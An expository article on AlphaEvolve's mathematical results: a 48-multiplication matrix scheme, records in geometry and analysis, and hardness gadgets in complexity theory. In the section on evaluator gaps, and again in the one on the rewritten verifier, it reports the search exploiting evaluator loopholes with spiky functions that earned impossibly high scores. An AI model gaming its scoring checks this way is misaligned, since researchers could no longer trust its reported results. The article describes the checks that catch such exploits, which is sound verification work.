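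because $Y^{-1}$ and $Y$ cancel in the middle. One can therefore apply the scheme to $XAY^{-1}$ and $YBZ^{-1}$ and afterwards undo $X$ and $Z$. All the extra steps only form sums with fixed coefficients, so they merge with the sums that the scheme forms anyway. The number of products remains 48, while almost every coefficient may change. Mathematicians call these changes De Groote transformations and treat two schemes as equivalent if such a transformation turns one into the other.

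Dumas and colleagues illustrate the idea in reverse. They apply a transformation containing $i$ to Strassen's scheme and get seven products full of complex coefficients, although the scheme works without them. They asked whether the complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme were also unnecessary.

To find out whether the scheme could be made rational, the mathematicians used its symmetries, which are transformations that only rearrange its 48 products. Two of the products generate all the others under a group of 32 symmetries, and four symmetries generate that group. A transformation that makes those two products and four symmetries rational therefore makes the whole scheme rational. The mathematicians had to satisfy only these six conditions, rather than check all 48 products, and they found a transformation that does so. AlphaEvolve's output was only a list of coefficients, so they had to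 uncover this structure themselves.

The rational scheme contains halves, quarters and eighths, so it works wherever division by 2 is possible, including real numbers, fractions and arithmetic modulo an odd number. It does not work in characteristic 2, where AlphaTensor's scheme needs only 47 multiplications, or in the wrap-around integer arithmetic of ordinary processors, where 2 has no inverse. Strassen's scheme works in both because its coefficients are all 1, −1 or 0.

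Moran and colleagues turned the conversion into a general test. They represent the coefficients of each product by three matrices, $O$, $P$ and $Q$, and multiply these together to get $M = OPQ$. A De Groote transformation replaces every $M$ by $XMX^{-1}$, with the same $X$ throughout. If some $X$ makes all of these real, there must also be a single matrix $S$ with

$$SM = \overline{M}S \quad\text{for every } M, \qquad S\overline{S} = I$$

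where the bar means replacing $i$ by $-i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first condition is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve. If there is no such $S$, there is no real version. If there is one, it leads to the right $X$, and the same steps give $Y$ and $Z$.

For AlphaEvolve's scheme, the test finds an $S$ and from it a rational scheme, in agreement with Dumas and colleagues. Moran and colleagues report that Kaporin's scheme is not equivalent to any scheme with real coefficients. The AlphaEvolve and Kaporin schemes therefore cannot be equivalent, because the rational form of AlphaEvolve's would then also be a rational form of Kaporin's. This means AlphaEvolve did not rediscover Kaporin's scheme or copy it in another form. Davis's objection applies with more force to Kaporin's scheme, since no De Groote transformation can remove its complex numbers.

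It is unclear whether two of Kaporin's articles contain the same scheme. Moran and colleagues cite "Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations", whereas Dumas and colleagues cite the November article, "Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares", and take the negative result to apply to the scheme in that article. If the schemes differ, the proof covers only the one that Moran and colleagues tested.

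Moran and colleagues also show that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no equivalent with whole-number coefficients. Their argument uses the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, which stays the same when $M$ becomes $XMX^{-1}$. If an equivalent whole-number scheme existed, every product of several $M$ matrices would have a whole number as its trace. In AlphaEvolve's scheme, two of the 48 matrices have a product with trace 1/2, so no equivalent scheme can avoid the halves that appear in the rational version. A non-equivalent scheme with 48 products and whole-number coefficients could still exist.

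### What the saved multiplication is worth

The count of 48 multiplications leaves out additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed numbers such as 1/2. The rational scheme needs 1,216 of these other operations if carried out naively. Dumas and colleagues reduced them to 315 by reusing intermediate sums. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) then found an equivalent scheme that needs only 204.

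If a scheme with $r$ products and $s$ other operations calls itself at every level, its total cost is roughly

$$\left(1 + \frac{s}{r-16}\right) n^{\log_4 r}$$

The 16 is the number of blocks in each matrix. The table compares this leading constant for the main candidates. Its Strassen row uses Winograd's variant, which needs fewer additions, and the "more accurate" scheme is a version that limits rounding errors.

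| Method for 4×4 | Products | Other operations | Leading constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 48 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Strassen–Winograd, two levels combined | 49 | 156 | 5.73 | 2.807 |
| Rational, first version | 48 | 315 | 10.84 | 2.792 |
| Rational, more accurate | 48 | 262 | 9.19 | 2.792 |
| Rational, fewest operations | 48 | 204 | 7.38 | 2.792 |

For a single pair of 4×4 matrices of numbers, the textbook method is best. It takes 112 operations in total, while the 48-product scheme with the fewest operations takes 252. A 48-product scheme can save work only when the matrix entries are themselves large blocks.

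The matrix size at which the 48-product scheme overtakes the Strassen variant depends on how many levels of recursion a program uses. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the scheme's lower exponent has to make up for its higher constant. By the figures in the table, this happens only at 13 levels, which means matrices with 67 million rows. At eight bytes per entry, one such matrix would fill about 36 petabytes.

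Programmers usually stop the recursion after a few levels and multiply the remaining blocks in the textbook way, which makes the comparison more favourable. With one level, the 48-product scheme uses one fewer block product than the 49-product scheme but 48 more operations on whole blocks. A textbook product of two blocks with $m$ rows takes $2m^3 - m^2$ operations, and an operation on a whole block takes $m^2$. The 48-product scheme therefore needs fewer operations in total once $m$ reaches 25, which means matrices with 100 rows. But the gain is small at any size, because one product in 49 is only 2% of the work. On real machines even that gain could disappear, because adding large blocks moves a lot of data through memory, which the operation count doesn't include.

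A program can reduce the constant further by converting the matrices into a different representation once at the start, doing all the recursive work there and converting the result back at the end. Dumas and colleagues reach a leading constant of 5.67 this way, compared with 5 for Strassen's method using the same technique. Counting only the leading terms, the 48-multiplication method would overtake Strassen's at about 4,500 rows. The real crossing point is higher because the conversions still add noticeable work at that size.

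Computers store real numbers with limited precision, and fast methods can magnify the resulting rounding errors because they add and subtract many intermediate values. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications*, first posted in March 2026, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic looked for the equivalent scheme that magnifies these errors least. Their bound on the largest error in the result grows as a power of the matrix size $n$, with an exponent of 2.772 for Strassen's scheme, 2.628 for the first rational 48-product scheme and 2.335 for the new one.

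These powers depend on how one measures the size of the input matrices. The figures above use the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the largest single entry is used instead, Strassen's scheme is slightly better, at 3.585 against 3.605. Dumas and colleagues prefer the first measure because it seems to predict actual errors better. In tests on random matrices, their scheme was more accurate than earlier fast methods, but it requires more of the other operations listed in the table.

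The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of such algorithms, lists all these variants and gives 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications. Sedoglavic compiled the catalogue, so it is a convenient record of the improvements but not an independent check of them.

No one seems to have reported a measured gain in running time. The improvements so far are in operation counts and accuracy. Dumas and colleagues still describe an efficient implementation as future work in the July 2026 revision of their first article. Such an implementation would have to order the operations so that the program stores few temporary blocks and uses the processor's fast memory well. The 23% speedup of Google's matrix kernel is a separate AlphaEvolve result and is not evidence that the 48-multiplication method runs faster.

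## AlphaEvolve's records in geometry, analysis and combinatorics

In the paper that announced the 48-multiplication method, Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems. They reported that it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a study of 67 problems that describes failures as well as successes. Some of the records had been beaten by the end of the year. Most are small improvements, so a loosely written evaluator could easily have produced a false one.

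The table gives a selection of the records in geometry and combinatorics from the first paper.

| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres touching a central unit sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 11 unit hexagons (less is better) | 3.943 | 3.931 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons (less is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 |
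| Sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square (more is better) | 2.634 | 2.635 |
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio of longest to shortest distance (less is better) | 12.890 | 12.889 |
| 11 points in a triangle of area 1, smallest triangle they form (more is better) | 0.036 | 0.0365 |
| Exponent for sums and differences of sets (more is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |

### What a match is worth

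The 75% figure is weaker evidence of the search's ability than it seems. Novikov and colleagues note that many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal, and so could not be beaten. The language model may also remember the answer to a problem. Georgiev and colleagues' later study of 67 problems included some with known solutions as tests. One was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be compared with the function itself. The extreme case is a Gaussian, or bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed a Gaussian immediately or after one or two rounds, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the model recognising the inequality.

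The search did worse when the model did not link the score to a known problem. The best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is known to be about 1.5675, but the search reached only 1.5080, and the model did not seem to connect the score with the literature. In another test, the researchers deliberately disguised the problem by asking for a function that would maximise a hidden score related to number theory, without saying that the score was a lower bound on how common prime numbers are. The search reached 0.938, while people using the same method had reached 0.9926.

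### Gaps in the evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues encountered a loophole on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. A function with narrow spikes at exactly those points would look far larger than it is. The search kept finding highly irregular functions that exploited this and received impossibly high scores.

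The researchers did not repeat that experiment, but they say they would fix it by restricting the search to step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can integrate these functions exactly. When the researchers applied this restriction to several related inequalities, it led to new bounds.

For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues kept a fast, imprecise evaluator and added a slower one. For an inequality about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated, one evaluator used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the other used exact fractions. For the Kakeya needle problem, where the goal is to arrange overlapping triangles so that they cover as little area as possible, a geometry library computed the area and the researchers confirmed it by sampling many points. For polynomials with coefficients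 1 and −1, the evaluator measured the polynomial's size at a limited number of points on a circle, and they repeated the measurement on a finer mesh after the search. These checks catch the errors a search is most likely to exploit, but they are not proofs. The paper's list of loopholes also includes unreliable answers from cheap language models, in experiments where the programs could query one.

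Some solutions were valid but useless. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often a small pattern must appear in a large network. The researchers were looking for a counterexample, but completely uniform networks always gave equality, so they lowered the score of anything close to uniform.

Constructions for infinitely many cases needed a longer chain of checks. A Kakeya set in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use few points. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction for every prime $p$ that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

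$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas of this kind, and the researchers compared them with the actual sizes for several primes. For $p = 5$, the formula and a direct count both give 53 of the 125 points. In one case, AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal proofs, turned the argument into a proof that a computer can verify line by line. In four dimensions there was no exact formula for comparison, and the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. The gain over earlier work was modest, since the two leading terms were the same as in the best known construction.

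### Integers for the 593 spheres

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, but it is at most 868, and the largest known arrangement gives a lower bound. AlphaEvolve raised that lower bound from 592 to 593 by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres.

During the search the evaluator worked with decimals. It placed the spheres around the centre, added up how much each pair overlapped, and treated a total below about $10^{-20}$ as good enough. A tiny overlap is still an overlap, however, and the result needed a proof. Novikov and colleagues gave one by publishing 593 points with whole-number coordinates that satisfy

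$$\min_{x\ne y}\|x-y\| \;\ge\; \max_x\|x\|$$

In words, no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin. This is enough because the squared distance between two points is

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$$

If the squared distance between $x$ and $y$, which is $\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, is at least as large as both $\|x\|^2$ and $\|y\|^2$, then $2\,x\cdot y$ is at most the smaller of $\|x\|^2$ and $\|y\|^2$, and so at most $\|x\|\,\|y\|$. The cosine of the angle between the points, $x\cdot y/(\|x\|\,\|y\|)$, is therefore at most ½, and the angle is at least 60 degrees. Spheres that touch the central one in directions at least 60 degrees apart do not overlap.

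The three-dimensional case can be checked by hand. The 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), each have squared length 2. The closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have squared distance 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The condition holds, so 12 spheres fit.

A program checks all 175,528 pairs of the 593 points by comparing squared distances with squared lengths. These are all whole numbers, so there is no rounding and no tolerance to choose. The points don't need to have equal lengths, which makes suitable whole numbers much easier to find.

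### Exact values for a step function

The records in analysis concern constants in inequalities. In one of them, $f$ is any function that is never negative, and its autoconvolution is

$$(f*f)(t)=\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

Mathematicians want to find the largest constant $C$ such that, for every function $f$ that is zero outside the interval from −¼ to ¼, the largest value of $f*f$ is at least $C$ times the square of the area under $f$. AlphaEvolve found a step function with 600 steps for which the largest value is 1.5053 times the square of the area, which proves that $C$ is at most 1.5053.

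A recheck has to find the true peak of $f*f$, which sampling could miss. For a step function this is easy. If the $n$ equal steps have heights $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the graph of $f*f$ consists of straight segments, so the peak must be at one of the points where two segments meet. Only $2n-1$ of these matter, and the bound is

$$C \;\le\; 2n\,\frac{\max_k \sum_{i+j=k} a_i a_j}{(a_1+\cdots+a_n)^2}$$

With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums are 2×2 = 4, 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and 1×1 = 1. The largest is 4, so the bound is 4 × 4/9 = 16/9, or about 1.778. Georgiev and colleagues note that ten steps are enough to beat $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$, which mathematicians once thought was the best possible value. For AlphaEvolve's function, a program must compute 1,199 sums.

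A checker can round the 600 heights to fractions without invalidating the bound. The result is a slightly different step function, but it is still never negative, and the formula gives its ratio exactly. Rounding may change the bound in a late decimal place.

### Circles that overlap slightly

Rounding can invalidate a packing, because the 26 circles must stay inside the unit square without overlapping, and in a good packing most of them touch a neighbour or a side of the square. An evaluator with no tolerance would therefore reject nearly every good packing, while one with too much tolerance would give higher scores to packings whose circles are slightly too big.

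Suppose the evaluator lets a circle stick out of the square, or two circles overlap, by up to $\varepsilon$. Shrinking every radius by $\varepsilon$ without moving the centres makes any such packing valid and reduces the sum of the 26 radii by $26\varepsilon$. A circle that stuck out by $\varepsilon$ now just touches the edge of the square, and two circles that overlapped by $\varepsilon$ now have a gap of $\varepsilon$ between them.

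Whether a record survives depends on how large its lead is. Consider a packing that beats an older, valid one by 0.00012:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Cost of the repair, $26\varepsilon$ | Lead after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000026 | 0.000094 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00026 | none |

A failed repair does not prove that the record is false, because a less crude repair might succeed. With the centres fixed, finding the best valid radii is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The final check can again be exact if all coordinates and radii are fractions. A program can then test, without taking square roots, whether $(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2$ is at least $(r_i+r_j)^2$ for each of the 325 pairs, and whether each of the 26 circles lies within the four walls.

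AlphaEvolve's own lead was larger. Novikov and colleagues give the sum in one place as 2.6358, compared with the previous best of 2.6340. With that lead of 0.0018, AlphaEvolve would still be ahead after the crude repair at any tolerance up to about 0.00007.

The number of published decimals can matter as much as the tolerance. For 11 points in a triangle, the earlier record is listed as 0.036 and AlphaEvolve's as just over 0.0365. The new record is higher if the older figure was rounded to the nearest thousandth, but if it was cut off after three decimals, the older construction could in principle be better, and we could only tell from its coordinates.

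Problems that require an exact equality are harder still, since neither rounding nor shrinking will produce one. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below $10^{-8}$, and they report designs for degrees 19 and 21 that improve on the literature. They describe these only as high-precision candidates. A proof would need to show that an exact design exists close to the approximate one, and they leave that to future work, so these records are less well established than the 593-sphere record.

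### Corrected and overtaken records

For the analytic constants, the longer study revised several of the figures announced in May. The last column gives the best value it lists.

| Constant | Before | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Best in the 67-problem study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of an autoconvolution (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5053 | 1.5032, AlphaEvolve |
| Flatness of an autoconvolution (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.961, AlphaEvolve |
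| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3102, Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380924, AlphaEvolve |

The second row measures how closely an autoconvolution can resemble a flat plateau, with 1 meaning a perfect one. AlphaEvolve's May record of 0.8962 used 50 steps and came from what Georgiev and colleagues call a quick experiment. By November 2025 Boyer and Li had reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust all the step heights in the direction that improves the result. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours. It also arrived at gradient methods, added some heuristics, and reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. They expect more steps to give a still higher value, so the May record was an early result on a problem that nobody had yet explored very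 far.

By contrast, after AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 for the first constant, Damek Davis (not the Davis who criticised the matrix result) tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on it.

AlphaEvolve's claim on the uncertainty inequality is the weakest of the four. Novikov and colleagues corrected their baseline from the 0.353 printed in the earlier paper to the 0.3523 its solution actually gives, which shrank AlphaEvolve's lead to 0.0002. However, they overlooked that mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials, so AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 improved one construction but not the state of the art. When Georgiev and colleagues switched to the better family, the search reached 0.3216, which still doesn't beat the 0.3102 that Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced but not published.

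One problem statement also changed between the May paper and the longer study. The May paper reports an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557 for the largest absolute value of $f*f$, where $f$ may take negative values. The longer study distinguishes this problem from one that uses the largest value of $f*f$ without taking absolute values, and the May paper's figures belong to that second problem. For the problem the May paper described, AlphaEvolve improved the earlier best from 1.4993 to 1.4688.

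After the hexagon packings were published, Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined them, and pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made the final arrangement completely symmetric. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a warning not to assume that the search will find ideas that seem obvious to people.

The record for sums and differences comes from a set $U$ of whole numbers, starting at 0, that produces more different differences than sums. If the number of differences is at most $2\max(U)+1$, the set proves a lower bound of

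$$1+\frac{\log\big(|U-U|\,/\,|U+U|\big)}{\log\big(2\max(U)+1\big)}$$

The set {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (from −3 to 3), which gives a lower bound of 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479 and then one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. Rechecking these bounds requires counting the distinct sums and differences of each set. AlphaEvolve's record stood for little more than a week before Robert Gerbicz and Fan Zheng raised the bound to about 1.173 in May and June 2025.

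A record is certain to stand only if it matches a proved limit. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports three such records, found with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. The task was to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. For an 11 by 21 grid, the search reached 116 ones, which earlier work had proved to be the maximum. Rechecking that grid means examining 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns. The paper's 41 other bounds are less impressive, because Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier lower bounds to compare them with, and the method fell short of the known maximum in three of the seven solved cases they tried.

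### Davis's objections

In his June 2025 comments, Davis asked how often AlphaEvolve's search fails, a question he had also raised about FunSearch. DeepMind had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and left out more than 37 others, supposedly to avoid clutter, an explanation Davis found lame. He asked, for instance, whether the team had tried the kissing problem only in dimension 11, where the gap between the known bounds is especially wide. He also asked how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the results had taken. DeepMind had been more open about matrix multiplication, where its table of 54 sizes includes two on which AlphaEvolve fell behind the best known result.

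The longer study answers much of the first complaint, because Georgiev and colleagues say they report every problem they tried, even those they tried only briefly. Their table of kissing numbers covers dimensions 1 to 11 and shows an improvement only in dimension 11. They also describe clear shortfalls. When AlphaEvolve tried to spread 200 points as far apart as possible on a sphere, the smallest distance between points was 0.2608, below the record of 0.2610. Its polynomials with coefficients 1 and −1 were noticeably worse than those already known beyond about degree 40. It found no counterexample to any of several famous conjectures, which is hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true.

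Georgiev and colleagues report some of the time and money they spent, but not for each problem. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and for the autoconvolution peak, many runs with a cheap model beat the earlier bound for a few dollars. Davis had also doubted how well the system would work without careful adjustment, and they largely confirm his suspicion. In their experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. One task was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. The record for the square of the set's size divided by $n$ was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it until the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set. It then reached 2.6390.

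Davis also objected that the results may not matter much. He conceded that he couldn't say how excited experts would be about a 593rd sphere, but he contrasted it with the two earlier papers on the 592-sphere arrangement. By his account, one found the arrangement through a general study of geometric symmetries and the other by extending a general optimisation method, and he expected both approaches to be more fruitful than an isolated arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues partly agree. They think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They add that experts could likely have matched some of the improvements by conventional means.

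The size of a numerical gain is a poor guide to its importance. In the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which concerns how much information different projections of a random point carry, AlphaEvolve improved one bound only in the eighth decimal place and another from 1.61226 to 1.668. The researchers were more interested in the shape of the solutions, which resembled bell curves and led Tao to a general theorem.

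AlphaEvolve's failure to confirm a bound was also useful. The de Bruin–Sharma problem is to determine how large a polynomial's critical points, where its slope is zero, can be compared with its roots when the roots add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain form hold, and tried to confirm this by using AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that violate all the others, but it could not. For polynomials of degree 5, for example, they had expected a constant of 0.6 in one of these inequalities, but the search found no polynomial that ruled out values down to about 0.543. They then noticed that they had not made full use of the condition that the roots add up to zero.

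The team searched for violations of two sharper inequalities and found none. This did not prove the inequalities, so the team could only state them as conjectures. After the study came out, the mathematician Tang proved both with a new method. Unlike Tao's two papers, Tang's proofs came from outside the team.

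## AlphaEvolve's contributions to proofs in complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires, and its theorems usually cover inputs of every size. Evolutionary search produces only finite objects, but some proofs depend on a single finite object, and finding a better one strengthens the theorem. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) use AlphaEvolve to improve one piece of a proof and leave the rest unchanged, a method they call "lifting". They obtained new limits on how well fast algorithms can solve several problems. In August 2026, another team used AlphaEvolve to help lower the bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a record that lasted less than two months.

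### How a gadget becomes a theorem

For many optimisation problems, theorists believe that no fast algorithm always finds the best solution, so they study how close a fast algorithm can get. In MAX-4-CUT, the task is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. An algorithm with a guarantee of 0.9 always achieves at least 90% of the largest possible number. A hardness theorem shows that a particular guarantee is NP-hard to achieve, meaning that no fast algorithm can offer it unless P = NP, which most theorists believe is false.

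The usual proof starts from a problem that is already known to be hard to approximate and translates it, piece by piece, into the new one. The recipe for translating one piece is called a gadget. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, illustrate the idea with a classic gadget that turns a condition on three true-or-false variables, "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", into ten conditions on at most two variables each. In its standard form, with one extra variable $z$ and a bar for "not", the ten are

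$$x_1,\quad x_2,\quad x_3,\quad z,\quad \bar x_1\lor\bar x_2,\quad \bar x_2\lor\bar x_3,\quad \bar x_3\lor\bar x_1,\quad x_1\lor\bar z,\quad x_2\lor\bar z,\quad x_3\lor\bar z$$

| How many of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true | Best choice of $z$ | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 6 |
| 1 | false | 7 |
| 2 | either | 7 |
| 3 | true | 7 |

Seven of the ten can hold if the original condition does, and only six if it doesn't. There are just 16 cases to check.

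Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of three-variable conditions that can all hold at once from lists in which barely more than 7/8 can. Now replace every condition with its ten. In the first kind of list, 70% of the new conditions can hold. In the second kind, the share is at most about

$$\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac{7}{10}+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{6}{10}=0.6875$$

An algorithm for the two-variable problem with a guarantee above 0.6875/0.7 = 55/56, or about 0.982, could therefore tell the two kinds apart. The 16 cases are enough to prove a theorem about lists of any length.

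### Better gadgets for cuts and tours

For MAX-4-CUT, Nagda and colleagues start from equations of the form $x+y+z=i$ modulo 4. AlphaEvolve's gadget is a network of 19 nodes, with up to 1,429 parallel edges between two nodes. It lowers the hardness limit from 85/86, or about 0.9884, to 0.987. A lower limit is a stronger result because it rules out more algorithms. The best known algorithm guarantees 0.857, so most of the gap remains.

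In the theorem, the gadget separates shares of 0.9349 and 0.9238, but their ratio is 0.988, not the claimed 0.987. One of the figures is probably a misprint, and anyone could settle this using the edge list in the appendix. Even 0.988 would be a slight improvement on 85/86.

The new limit for MAX-3-CUT is 55/57, or about 0.965. This beats 67/68, the best earlier result from a standard gadget reduction, but not the overall record of 16/17, or about 0.941, which Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright proved with a purpose-built reduction. Nagda and colleagues thank Venkatesan Guruswami, who isn't a co-author, for pointing them to the Austrin paper, which also contains the 85/86 baseline.

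A later version of the paper adds the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Nagda and colleagues raise the limit from 117/116 to 111/110, and a higher limit is stronger because the goal is to minimise length. A satisfied equation adds 13 to the length in the old gadget and a violated one adds 14, while in AlphaEvolve's gadget they add 10 and 11, a larger relative difference. This problem needed the most human work because earlier proofs analysed the gadget together with everything around it, so the team first had to rewrite the argument to let a program score a gadget by itself. They concede that standard optimisation software might have found this gadget if someone had known in advance how many extra nodes to allow.

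### Ramanujan graphs with large cuts

The gadget theorems concern worst-case inputs. Nagda and colleagues also studied typical inputs, using large random networks, or graphs, in which every node has $d$ edges. They asked how low an upper bound a fast method can certify on the share of edges cut by any division of such a graph into two groups. The method must never certify a false bound, and it must succeed on almost all of these graphs.

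Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu found a way to bound the answer with one small graph. They start with a small graph that has a large cut, make many copies of each node, and replace each edge with a random pairing between the copies of its two ends. Putting every copy in the same group as its original gives the large graph a cut with the same share of edges as the small one. A method that certifies a lower maximum share for random graphs cannot certify that bound for the large graph, where it is false, so the method could distinguish such graphs from truly random ones.

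Kunisky and Yu conjecture that no fast method can do this, at least after a little random noise is added, if the small graph is a Ramanujan graph. A graph with d edges at each node is Ramanujan if all eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix, apart from the largest, lie between $-2\sqrt{d-1}$ and $2\sqrt{d-1}$. By this measure, its edges are spread about as evenly as those of a random graph. If the conjecture is true, any Ramanujan graph with a large cut limits what a fast method can certify. The same argument works for large independent sets, which are sets of nodes with no edges between them.

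Their own graphs had up to 10 nodes (Nagda and colleagues say 12 elsewhere), while AlphaEvolve's had up to 163. If the conjecture holds, the true answer in the table lies between the limit from the graphs and the bound that a fast method can certify.

| Problem | Limit from earlier graphs | Limit from AlphaEvolve's graphs | Certifiable, new | Certifiable, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cut, $d=3$ | 17/18 ≈ 0.944 | 17/18 ≈ 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
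| Largest cut, $d=4$ | 7/8 = 0.875 | 113/124 ≈ 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Largest independent set, $d=3$ | 11/24 ≈ 0.458 | 17/36 ≈ 0.472 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
| Largest independent set, $d=4$ | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 74/163 ≈ 0.454 | 0.457 | 0.464 |

Much of the narrowing comes from the certifiable bounds, which the researchers improved by ordinary mathematics. For the largest cut with $d=3$, AlphaEvolve only reproduced the known value.

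These graphs are easy to check because the search delivered each cut along with its graph. The evaluator only had to compute the eigenvalues and count the edges in the given cut. Any large cut will do, so it didn't have to find the largest one, which would take exponential time. But a search can fail even when candidates are easy to check. Nagda and colleagues also looked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s whose existence is an open question. A program can test a candidate quickly, but AlphaEvolve didn't find a valid matrix. It also couldn't reproduce the matrix of order 428, although a construction is on the internet.

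### A verifier that the search rewrote

Gadgets are much slower to check. A brute-force evaluator has to try every assignment of nodes to groups. There are $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, for the largest MAX-3-CUT gadget and $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion, for the MAX-4-CUT gadget. Even for MAX-3-CUT, the search slowed down badly at 11 nodes.

Nagda and colleagues therefore ran a second search, in which AlphaEvolve rewrote the evaluator. They scored each candidate evaluator by the largest network size it could handle in an average of one second on a collection of artificial test networks. The final versions were about 10,000 times faster than brute force at the sizes the team needed. For MAX-4-CUT, much of the gain came from skipping groups of assignments that could not contain the best one.

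Such shortcuts are risky because an evaluator that wrongly skips the assignment with the largest cut may overestimate the penalty for violating an equation, making the gadget look better than it is. The search would then favour gadgets that trigger the error, much as AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the 67-problem study.

As safeguards during the search, each new evaluator had to give the right answers on the artificial networks, and a separate language model had to judge its code correct. Nagda and colleagues found each test too lenient by itself but the combination sufficient. The team could not compute the right answers for the largest networks by brute force, so it used answers from earlier evolved evaluators that had passed the same tests. An error in one of those evaluators could have led the team to test later ones against wrong answers.

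The researchers read the final evaluators and judged them correct, but the theorems don't depend on that judgement because they also checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force method, which skips nothing. This check catches any error that the evolved shortcuts let through. It can't reveal a mistake in the written proof about which conditions a gadget must satisfy, because the brute-force program tests those same conditions.

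Other people have checked parts of the work. Pasin Manurangsi reproduced some early gadgets by hand, including a nine-node one for MAX-3-CUT, and Uri Feige found an error in an appendix of an earlier version. No outside team seems to have published a recheck of the 19-node gadget, although the edge list is public and an ordinary computer could check all 275 billion assignments.

### A lower exponent for matrix multiplication

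AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method shows only that the exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is at most about 2.792. The much lower records from 1990 to August 2026 all start from a pattern of multiplications that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd introduced. Large powers of this pattern take relatively few multiplications to compute, and mathematicians can extract many separate matrix products from them.

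Suppose, ignoring small losses, that $2^C$ multiplications yield $2^E$ separate products of matrices with $2^M$ rows. Each product is worth $2^{M\omega}$ multiplications, so the total value $2^{E+M\omega}$ can't exceed the cost $2^C$. This gives

$$\omega \le \frac{C-E}{M}$$

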